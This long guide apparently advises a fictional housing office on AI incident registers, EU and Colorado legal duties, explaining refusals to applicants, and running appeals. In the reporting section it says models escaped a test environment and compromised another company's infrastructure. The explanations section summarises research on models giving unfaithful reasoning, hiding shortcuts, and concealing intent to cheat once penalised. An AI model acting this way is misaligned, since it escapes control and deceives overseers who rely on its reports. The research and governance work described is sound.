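| First action | Digital manager saved the settings and outputs, then restored version 4.1 on 15 September. Risk manager paused deletion of records. |
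| Cause | Version 4.2 shortened long files and dropped the heading for medical documents. The office's tests looked only for false statements. Caseworkers had 18 minutes a file and relied on the summaries. |
| Look-back | 3,000 applications from 15 June to 15 September. Intake lists show a medical or disability document in 360. The stored summaries omit it in 90, of which 38 ended in refusal. |
| Comparison | In the three months before the update, summaries omitted such documents in 6 of 350 files. Staff reread those files too and found no wrong decisions. |
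| People affected | Caseworkers new to the cases reread all 90 files. They found 14 wrong refusals, including the two appeals, and five offers of unsuitable homes. |
| Owners | Digital manager for the software and tests; head of housing for the file target |
| Repair | Weekly test for omissions; a screen that lists every document the summary does not cite; half an hour for any file with medical evidence |
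| Notified | The vendor on 15 September and the 19 affected applicants by 2 October |
| Closure | Risk manager, 30 October, after version 4.1 passed the new test and logs confirmed the longer reading time. Version 4.2 stays off. Next check on 30 January. |

Only two of the 14 people whom the office wrongly refused had appealed, so without the look-back it would probably not have found the other 12. Because the office had kept both the intake lists and the raw summaries, staff had to reread only 90 files, which takes 45 hours at half an hour each. Without the summaries, they would have had to reread all 360 files with medical documents, which takes 180 hours. Without either record, they would have had to reread 3,000 files, which takes 1,500 hours. The entry names no applicants, so managers can share it widely while the case numbers stay in a restricted file. The office decides separately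 what it owes the 19 people, including any compensation.

### Signs of a failing register

A register with no near misses is suspicious if caseworkers reject 30 recommendations a month. Either they are not reporting the errors or nobody is reading the reports. Closed entries that give the cause as "human error" or leave it blank are another bad sign, especially if the same failure keeps returning.

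The complaints manager can compare the list of appeals with the incident register each month to check whether appeals are being recorded. If applicants won 12 appeals and only four appear in the register, someone should find out whether AI contributed to the other eight.

The office can also compare two independent searches to estimate how many failures it is missing. Suppose caseworkers report 12 faulty summaries in a month, and an auditor who has not seen their reports checks the same cases and finds 15. Three summaries appear on both lists. The auditor found a quarter of the caseworkers' 12, so if she also found a quarter of all faulty summaries, the total is about 15 ÷ 0.25, or 60. The two lists together contain 24 different summaries, which leaves about 36 undiscovered. This method, which biologists use to count fish, will underestimate the total if some errors are obvious to everyone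 and others, such as omissions, are hard for anyone to see. With only three matches, the estimate is also very rough.

### Reporting to outside schemes

In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, so that countries can compare reports. It creates no duty to report. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, is a public collection of harms and near-harms. Anyone can submit a case, and its editors rely mainly on news reports. Of these schemes, only Article 73 of the AI Act has legal force.

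| | OECD framework | AI Incident Database | AI Act Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any body that adopts the framework | Anyone | The provider of a high-risk system |
| What it covers | Incidents and hazards | Harms and near-harms | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | None | None | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
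| Value to the housing office | A shared vocabulary for its own register | Examples for training and testing | A possible investigation by a regulator |

According to DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The housing case might qualify if the refusal left the woman seriously ill in a damp flat. It is less certain to qualify as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, because the EU's equality directives prohibit disability discrimination at work but not in housing. *AI Act Incident Notification* criticises the Act's approach to seriousness as vaguer than the OECD's.

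The European Commission was required to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, under the EU AI Act (Springlex, 2024). It released a draft that September. It wanted to align the incident reporting scheme with the OECD framework wherever possible (European Commission, 2025). Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. The guidance was still a draft when Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, listed it after the July 2026 amendment.

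Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed other high-risk duties, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. A housing vendor could still argue that it has nothing to report yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Also, if a high-risk system is already on the market when those rules take effect, the amended Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly, apart from the 2030 deadline for public authorities.

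The deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident is also postponed, so a vendor might never learn of the 14 wrong refusals unless the office chooses to report them or the contract requires it. If the vendor also made the underlying model, its report would go to the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Other reports go to national authorities, which have seven days to take appropriate measures.

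Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public and EU regulators. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

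### What incident databases miss

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, a record at the time. The invented housing office alone would produce 600 wrong refusal recommendations a year, and few if any would appear in a newspaper. The database is therefore a better guide to the types of failure than to their frequency.

Hospitals offer better evidence on how much voluntary reporting misses, because researchers can compare the reports with patients' records. The inspector general of the US health department found in 2012 that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed patients in a sample. In most of these cases, staff had not thought they needed to report the event. Classen and colleagues (2011) reviewed the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals and compared three ways of finding harm, including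 voluntary reports. Together the methods found 393 harmful events, and voluntary reports identified four of them.

Offices that use AI could report incidents more or less reliably than hospitals do. A nurse can often see that a patient has fallen, while a caseworker who trusts a summary won't notice that it leaves out a letter. But software can compare every summary with an intake list, which is easier than reviewing a medical record. In either setting, the number of reports depends on people's willingness to report as well as the number of failures, so a rise after an office installs a reporting button may mean that people are reporting a larger share of failures.

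### Blame and candour in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

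That volume suggests that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and know what protection they have. It does not prove that the scheme prevented crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. Pilots also have a stronger personal reason to report than caseworkers do, because pilots share the danger with their passengers, while a wrong refusal harms the applicant and not the caseworker.

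The housing office could let staff report mistakes to the risk manager, who does not supervise them, and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report within ten days. The promise should not cover deliberate falsification or hiding an error. It should not affect the applicant's rights either, because the office can protect a caseworker from punishment and still correct her decision. Anonymity is harder to promise, since colleagues in a small office may recognise a case from one detail. Several landlords could solve this by sending reports to a shared outside body.

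### Whether a register creates legal exposure

Lawyers may warn that claimants can use a register as evidence against the office. Entry 27 would help a claimant prove that the office's software dropped evidence of disability and that nobody had tested for this fault. A court could order the office to disclose the entry, and a public body may also have to release it under freedom-of-information law. An entry that stays open for months is more damaging, because it proves that the office knew about the fault and kept using the model.

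But much of this evidence exists anyway, in appeal files, emails and the vendor's logs. Without a register, the office would have found it harder to notice that the two appeals had the same cause, and version 4.2 would have kept producing wrong refusals, leading to further claims. A dated entry can also help the office by proving that it restored the old version within a day and searched for other victims. Colorado's Act requires deployers to keep records that demonstrate compliance, so an office it covers would create evidence even without a register.

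Reporting to a regulator carries a related risk, because a claimant could use the facts in the report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That position concerns makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and it does not prevent such use.

The exposure is therefore real, but the office can limit it by recording facts and leaving out legal conclusions. The risk manager can write "the summary omitted the letter in 90 of 360 files", which staff can act on, but is not qualified to conclude that "we discriminated against disabled people". Legal advice belongs in a separate file, where the law may keep it confidential. Sending the whole register through the lawyers to gain the same protection would be a mistake, because caseworkers who need to know that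 version 4.2 drops medical letters could no longer read it.

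## Telling affected people about the AI and giving them reasons

Only two of the 14 people whom the housing office wrongly refused under version 4.2 appealed. One was the woman with the damp flat, who knew her refusal letter was wrong when it stated that she had supplied no medical evidence. Suppose another of the 14 was a man who had sent a hospital letter about his heart. The office told him only that his application "did not meet our criteria for medical priority". He assumed that someone had read the hospital letter and decided he was not ill enough, so he did not appeal.

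### Use, role and reasons

An office can tell an applicant that it uses AI, what the AI did in his case, and why the office decided against him. Each of these gives him something different to object to.

| What the office tells the man | Example | What he can dispute | What he still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses AI | "We use AI to help us process applications" | The use of AI at all | Whether it affected his case |
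| The AI's part in his case | "A language model summarised your file and recommended refusal" | The way the office decided, such as relying on a summary | Whether the summary was wrong |
| The reason for refusal | "We found no medical evidence in your file" | The fact itself, by sending the letter again | How the office missed it |

The man can argue that the outcome is wrong only if he is given a specific reason for it. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) sets out the stages of a challenge: someone learns of a harmful decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether a challenge is warranted, and then makes the argument. The man stopped at the third stage because nothing in his letter looked mistaken. If he had known that a model had summarised his file, he might have asked whether anyone had read the rest of it.

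An affected person also needs to know whom to ask. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds*, a research note on an Italian case from October 2026, describes an employee of the Italian post office who applied through a portal for a loan that carried the post office's brand, though the lender was Deutsche Bank. The note argues that a refused applicant must first find out who made the decision and who holds the file. The same confusion could arise if a council sends out letters about decisions that a housing association made.

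### What European law requires

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an Austrian operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, and an Austrian court found that the company had neither told her enough nor properly explained why it couldn't.

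In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" and show the customer which of her personal data was used to reach the result and how. Giving her the algorithm or a description of every computing step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The court suggested that a company could instead tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

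The ruling also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude all trade secrets from the right of access.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies to decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most types of high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. The article can apply even if a caseworker made the final decision. The Act does not define "main elements", so an office might argue that "medical priority" is one.

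Article 26 separately requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists with decisions about them. The EU has postponed that duty along with most others for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter and appears to have applied since August 2026. But as with incident reports, an office could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules take effect.

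Consumer credit has a broader rule. Since 20 November 2026, a revised EU directive has let people ask for a comprehensible explanation and a human review whenever their credit assessment involves automated processing. SmarterArticles notes that this avoids the argument over whether a decision was "solely" automated.

Many duties to give reasons apply whether or not an office uses AI, so it can't escape them by switching to a tool that only summarises. In England, a council that decides against a homeless applicant must give her written reasons and tell her about her right to a review. In the United States, Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires understandable notice for a wide range of government decisions.

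### Colorado's notice after an adverse outcome

Colorado's Act requires two notices. Before using the system, a deployer must disclose that it will do so, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to get more information, correct wrong data and ask for human review.

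The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's rules required the notice to give the principal reasons "with specificity". The examples in the first column of the table come from that draft. The last column is based on a stricter test.

| Reason given | Adequate under the August draft? | Could the person challenge it? |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's internal standards or policies | No | No, because it identifies no fact |
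| Credit score and length of employment | Yes | Partly. She can check both but does not know what the organisation required |
| Health condition information | Yes | Hardly. She can't tell what the organisation read or concluded |
| Too little rental history in the application, so a deposit of $2,500 | Yes | Partly. She can send more but does not know how much is enough |
| Income above the programme's $75,000 limit, which means automatic refusal | Yes | Yes. She can compare her income with the limit |

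The third example would not have helped the man with the heart condition much. An office could tell him that it refused him because of his "health condition information", and he would still believe that someone had considered the hospital letter.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed with the department in October, also objects to reasons that name only a category of data. A reason becomes contestable when it states both the fact on file and the standard that fact failed to meet. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, how the employer applied the rule, or the inference it drew.

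Other parts of the August draft would help more. If an organisation decided against someone because information was missing, it had to tell them so and list what else it needed. The man would then have learned that the office thought he had sent no medical evidence. The draft also required the organisation to disclose any score behind the decision, such as 82 out of 100 for the predicted risk of property damage, and any inference and the data behind it.

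These examples can guide drafting but are not settled law, so an office should compare any wording it borrows with the rules adopted in November. Crenshaw's comments show that the October draft still required deployers to name each source of personal data, including data brokers. It also let people request the system's scores, recommendations and other inferences about them. The Chamber of Commerce objected that people could use a disclosed score to work out how a model detects fraud. That concern is serious for fraud checks, but disclosing a recommendation to refuse housing for lack of medical evidence would give people little information they could use to cheat.

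Under the August draft, a deployer would also break the rules if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why the system had influenced the decision. This requirement is particularly hard to meet with generative AI. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the reasons behind an individual output. The problem is easy to overlook with a language model, because it will generate reasons for any output, whether or not they are accurate.

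### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Suppose the caseworker asks the model why it recommended refusing the man. The model writes a clear paragraph about his income, his tenancy and his lack of medical need, but nothing ensures that the paragraph matches the calculations behind the recommendation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives a small example of this. Researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the one, as schools teach. The answer was right, but the model had not used that method.

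Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning could influence the answer. Researchers call such reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what drove the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length and detail are poor signs of faithfulness.

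In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a similar gap in decisions about people. They gave language models job applications that differed only in details suggesting the candidate's race or sex. When they added realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so each rejected candidate would have received reasons that looked legitimate.

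Experiments that plant hints may exaggerate how often models give unfaithful reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) instead used ordinary questions in reversed pairs, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes answered yes to both and argued plausibly for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The same Sonnet model did not mention most of the hints in Chen's experiment, so its low rate here does not prove that its reasoning is faithful in general.

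All these models are now old, but newer training methods can create the same fault. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally penalised a model for shortcuts that appeared in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had seen the same pattern in a deliberate experiment, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Neither result shows how often current models hide their reasons in office work, but both show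 that a model's explanations can look cleaner because it discloses less.

The office should therefore never rely on the model's own account to tell an applicant "the AI recommended refusal because…". The account can still give a caseworker something to check. If the model wrote that the man had sent no medical evidence, the caseworker can check the file for it, whether or not that claim caused the recommendation.

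Changing the input gives better evidence of the cause. The digital manager could run the man's file 20 times unchanged and 20 times with a sentence about the hospital letter added to the summary. If the model recommended refusal in 18 of the first 20 runs and three of the second 20, the missing sentence clearly affected the recommendation. The Court of Justice has similarly suggested describing how different data would have changed the result. Testing every refusal this way would take too long, but the office could test disputed cases and the most common reasons.

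### The system's factors and the office's grounds

Even a perfect explanation of the model would not justify the refusal. Thornhill separates the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. A factor might be that the word "temporary" in a tenancy agreement strongly affects the model's output. A reason is a rule and a fact the office is prepared to defend, such as a rule that medical priority requires evidence from a clinician and a finding that the file contains none.

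*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) makes a similar distinction between descriptive explanations, which set out how a system reached an output, and justificatory ones, which address why the decision was right. It notes that only justificatory explanations fully support a challenge. Descriptive explanations are still useful to applicants. If an applicant's nationality influenced the model's output, the office's stated grounds might look flawless, and only evidence of which factors affected the output would reveal the discrimination.

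The reasons given for a decision have to come from the person who made it. If a caseworker refused an applicant only because the model recommended it, a letter that lists other reasons is false, however reasonable they sound. The caseworker should record the rule and the fact she relied on, and the document that supports the fact, before asking the model to draft anything. The model can then put her notes into plain English, and she can check that it has added no other reasons.

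The research paper *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, by Freiesleben, Meding and König, offers a guide to what else the letter should contain. As MCML's *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Work on Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) summarises it, most research on explanations has helped people change their circumstances to get a better result next time. Telling the man that he would qualify with a more serious illness is an explanation of this sort. It does not help him prove that the office was wrong. The paper identifies three types of evidence that can justify reversing a decision:

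- **Incorrect facts**, such as a payslip that the model misread. The letter can expose these by stating the figures the office used.
- **Neglected evidence** that should have changed the result, such as the hospital letter. A list of the documents considered would expose the gap.
- **Predictive multiplicity**, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. With a language model, repeated runs that give different recommendations are a similar warning, and the office could disclose them on request.

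### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Most experiments on explanations have tested people who use AI advice rather than people affected by a decision. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) also found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

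*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) is one of the few experiments to put participants in the applicant's position. It presented 267 people with a loan application. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either perception. The study measured how people felt but did not test whether they could spot a wrong decision, so an office could score well on the same questions by writing persuasive refusals.

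Applicants have an advantage that participants in most of these experiments lacked, because they know their own circumstances. The man can't judge a paragraph about how a language model weighs medical need, but he knows he sent a hospital letter. An explanation is therefore more likely to help him find a mistake if it is about his file rather than the software.

The office can test this before it changes its letters. It could give 80 volunteers a short case history and a refusal that contains a mistake, using the old wording for half of them and the new wording for the rest, and count how many in each group find the mistake. The number of appeals would be a poor substitute, because a fall after the new letters go out could mean that applicants now understand correct refusals or that they find wrong ones more convincing.

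### Public registers of government AI

A public register lists the AI systems that a government uses. Canada's federal government published its first register in November 2025, covering more than 400 systems, and UK government departments publish similar records. People can learn from a register that AI is in use, but usually not what it did in their case or why the decision went against them.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, call this visibility and distinguish it from contestability, which requires that an affected person can learn of the AI's influence, challenge the decision and get it corrected. They cite a study which found that Canada's register offered visibility without contestability. They also examined 49 governance documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina tells its agencies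 to notify people whom AI may affect, but the framework containing this instruction explicitly creates no enforceable right, so people who aren't notified have no right under it to demand notice.

According to Gaikwad and colleagues, the US government has required federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI since 2020. A 2024 memorandum added notice to individuals, a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeal but dropped the notice and the opt-out. People can still appeal, but they have one fewer way to learn that AI was involved.

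Registers are more useful to those who look for patterns, such as journalists, auditors and charities. If the housing office's entry had shown that version 4.2 ran from 15 June to 15 September, an advice charity that saw two strange refusals could have warned its other clients from that period. Gaikwad and colleagues propose four questions for any such document: who is affected, what harm someone is tracking, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. A register that includes the last two answers at least helps people seek a remedy. It still can't replace a letter, because hardly anyone checks a register before deciding whether to believe a refusal.

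### Rewriting the refusal

The office sent the man this letter:

> We assessed your application with the help of advanced technology and reviewed it carefully. It did not meet our criteria for medical priority. Please contact us if you have any questions.

It mentions technology without stating what the technology did, names no rule or fact, and invites questions rather than an appeal. The following version would have gone out on the same day, with the same mistake still undiscovered:

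> I have refused your application for medical priority.
>
> Our rule 4 gives priority to people whose home makes a serious health condition worse. We need evidence of this from a doctor, nurse or therapist. I found none in your file.
>
> I considered your application form, your tenancy agreement and your payslips for April, May and June. I did not consider anything else you sent.
>
> A language model, version 4.2, summarised your file and recommended refusal. I read its summary and opened the documents listed above.
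>
> If you sent medical evidence, or if anything here is wrong, you can appeal by 20 August. Call [number] or reply to this letter. Someone else will look at your case. You can ask us for the summary and for a list of every document we hold.
>
> [Name], caseworker, 20 July

The man can now see that the hospital letter is missing from the list, and he can point that out without knowing anything about AI. Whoever hears the appeal can see from the fourth paragraph where the error probably began.

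The third paragraph is uncomfortable for the office because in it the office admits that the caseworker decided without reading the whole file. A head of housing who does not want to send that sentence can give caseworkers the half hour they need to read everything. If the office deletes the sentence but still gives caseworkers only 18 minutes, the new letter will have the same fault as the old one.

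The list of documents has to come from the log of what the caseworker opened. If the model wrote the list, it might include the hospital letter only because the letter is in the file, and the man would again believe that someone had read it.

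## Running an appeal and judging whether it works

In the rewritten letter, the housing office gives the man until 20 August to appeal and promises that someone else will look at his case. The appeals officer is the appeal reviewer, the person who reconsiders a decision after the affected person challenges it. She can correct the refusal only if his appeal reaches her, she reads the hospital letter, and she has the power to reverse the decision herself.

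### What contesting a decision is for

American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on system-wide measures, such as checks before an organisation starts using a tool. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for adding an individual right, modelled on due process, to challenge a decision. System-wide checks can miss an error in one person's case, and that person may be the only one who knows about it.

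Kaminski and Urban sort existing schemes along two axes. One runs from precise rules, such as "answer within 45 days", to broad standards, such as "let the person contest the decision". The other runs from schemes that only set a procedure to schemes that also establish substantive rights. A purely procedural appeal obliges the office to listen to the man. He also needs a rule that entitles him to win. Here, that is the office's own rule that a person with a serious condition and a clinician's evidence gets medical priority.

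In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso asked participants to choose between hypothetical review processes. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They also tended to see a process as fair if they thought it likely to favour them, so the findings can help predict which processes people will trust and use, but they are poor evidence of which process gets more cases right.

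*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) treats contestability as a property that designers build into a system. It draws five features from a review of earlier research: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders scrutinise the system. It also lists practices for developing and running the system, including quality checks after deployment and oversight by third parties. This work has to start early, because adding an appeal form later won't recover a summary that nobody saved.

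### Four legal rights to human review

| Law | Which decisions | What the person can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions that rest on a contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision | No right if a person genuinely decided |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The same, plus information about the decision | The same |
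| California's privacy regulations | Significant decisions by covered businesses without human involvement | Either an opt-out from the technology or an appeal to a human | The business chooses which to offer |
| Colorado's Act | Adverse outcomes that an AI output materially influenced | Meaningful human review and reconsideration | Only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

None of the first three rights applies if the caseworker read the file carefully, so an applicant she still wrongly refused cannot use them to get a second look. In some fields, an ordinary right of appeal fills this gap. In England, for example, a homeless applicant can ask the council to review most adverse decisions, whatever part software played.

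California's two options are an opt-out before the decision and an appeal after it. An applicant who opts out does not have to spot an error, but she has to guess whether the alternative process will treat her better. An appeal helps only those who notice that something is wrong. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for technology used solely to assess someone's ability to perform in a job or course, if it works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully.

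The Colorado General Assembly's text defines the review in more detail. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must not "default to the system output", and needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it. An applicant can't sue over a missing review, because only the Attorney General can enforce the right.

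The limit to what is "commercially reasonable" could have swallowed the right. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's rules put the burden of proof on the deployer, which would need specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. The assessment would weigh seven factors:

- the type of review required
- the size of the harm
- whether the harm can be reversed
- the value of looking at the primary evidence
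- the deployer's size and capacity
- the extra cost and technical feasibility
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

The draft presumed that review was reasonable if the outcome was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". A deployer could rebut this by showing that review was technically or financially impossible, or could not change the result. The last ground is awkward because an organisation often can't know whether a review would change the result until someone has done it. The draft's example applied the presumption to a company that declined to renew a tenant's lease, so an ordinary housing refusal might well qualify.

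The department revised these rules in October, and the section on human review became Rule 8.7. Crenshaw complained that Rule 8.7 was still more prescriptive than the Act. The August details below are useful as a model for an appeal procedure, but a Colorado office needs to check each one against the rules adopted on 19 November.

### The housing office's procedure

The times in this table are the invented office's own limits.

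| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive | The office accepts an appeal by telephone, letter, web form or in person | One month after the refusal, or later with a good reason |
| 2. Acknowledge and pause | The applicant gets a name and a date for the answer, and the office suspends any harm it can | Two working days |
| 3. Share the file | The office sends the document list, the model's output and the caseworker's notes | Five working days |
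| 4. Assign | The case goes to an appeals officer who had no part in the refusal | Five working days |
| 5. Add evidence | The applicant comments on the file and sends anything that is missing | Ten working days after she gets the file, or longer if she asks |
| 6. Decide afresh | The appeals officer reads the file, then the recommendation | Day 28 |
| 7. Answer | The applicant gets a decision with specific reasons | Day 30 |
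| 8. Record | The appeals officer enters any AI failure in the incident register | Before closing the appeal |

The exception for late appeals is important. The woman with the damp flat was refused in July and appealed in September, so a strict one-month limit would have barred her appeal, and the office might have kept using version 4.2 for months longer.

### An easy channel

An applicant who has just been refused housing may have no printer, little English or no phone credit. Colorado's August draft required at least two ways to submit a request, including an online one if the deployer had a website, and the adverse notice had to link to them. The process had to have as few steps as possible and be available at any hour. Deployers could not make people create a new account, charge them to verify their identity, or retaliate against them for submitting a request. The form had to let people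 explain what they disputed and attach evidence.

California similarly requires a business that offers appeals to explain how to submit one and to let the consumer supply information. Article 22(3) does not specify a channel for appeals, though the GDPR generally requires organisations to make it easy and free for people to use their rights under it. The UK's 2025 Act adds a duty to help people complain about breaches of data protection law, for example with an electronic form, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. Because that duty concerns the handling of data, it would not by itself get the man's medical priority reconsidered.

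The office can test its appeal channel by asking a few volunteers to file an appeal using only a phone and the refusal letter. If some of them give up, real applicants will too.

### Access to the file

Under Colorado's August draft, the woman could request both the summary and the recommendation. She could then compare them with the list of what she sent and notice the missing letter in minutes.

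Under the Act, she could also ask the deployer to correct facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. To get "recommend refusal" changed to "recommend approval", she would have to ask for a review. If the office had bought a record of rent arrears from another company and had no document to support it, her statement that the record was wrong would be enough under the draft. The office would then have to run the decision again with the corrected facts and send her the result.

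The draft allowed 45 days to answer a request for data and another 45 to complete a review, so someone who needs the file before writing her appeal could wait 90 days. The housing office avoids this by sending the file as soon as she appeals, without waiting for a separate request. Third parties may hold some of the data. Crenshaw reports that the October draft gave deployers 15 days to list these third parties, and asks for 45 days because large firms have many suppliers.

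### A pause on the harm

An appeal against the end of emergency accommodation is of little use if the family is on the street when it succeeds. The August draft required deployers to suspend an adverse outcome during a review "where possible". Neither Article 22(3) nor the UK's safeguards suspend a decision while it is being reviewed. English councils may house a homeless applicant while they review her case, but usually don't have to.

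SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and banks, objects in its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) that the Act grants a right to request review but never mentions a suspension. This is a reasonable reading of the text, but the practical case for a pause is still strong where delay decides the outcome. In a comment that Contestability published on the October draft, Thornhill asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending.

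Pausing a refusal is harder than pausing an eviction. If the office holds a flat empty for each of the 40 people who appeal every month, it keeps 40 other families waiting, most of whom have a better claim. A less disruptive measure is to keep the applicant's original place in the queue, so that she does not go to the back if her appeal succeeds. The office could reserve a flat only where the appeal points to specific evidence that nobody considered, or where the applicant's health is at immediate risk.

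### A fresh appeal reviewer

People who review their own decisions have a reason to find them correct. The August draft required that, "whenever feasible", the appeal reviewer be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. The reviewer needed enough knowledge of the subject given the harm at stake, and training in making accurate decisions and in the information the system considers. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the organisation had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. English homelessness reviews go slightly further, since an officer who conducts one must be senior to the original decision-maker and must not have been involved in the original decision.

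The European and Californian rights specify less about the reviewer's independence, partly because they apply when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so the reviewer is the first human to consider the case. Under regulators' guidelines on the GDPR, the reviewer should still have the authority to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including whatever the applicant adds.

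SIFMA argues that competence and authority matter more than organisational separation. It does not want the rule to force banks to build a separate department, and it asks that existing complaint and dispute procedures be accepted as enough. A specialist from the same department may well notice an error that a generalist from outside it would miss. In a small office, only one other person may understand the criteria.

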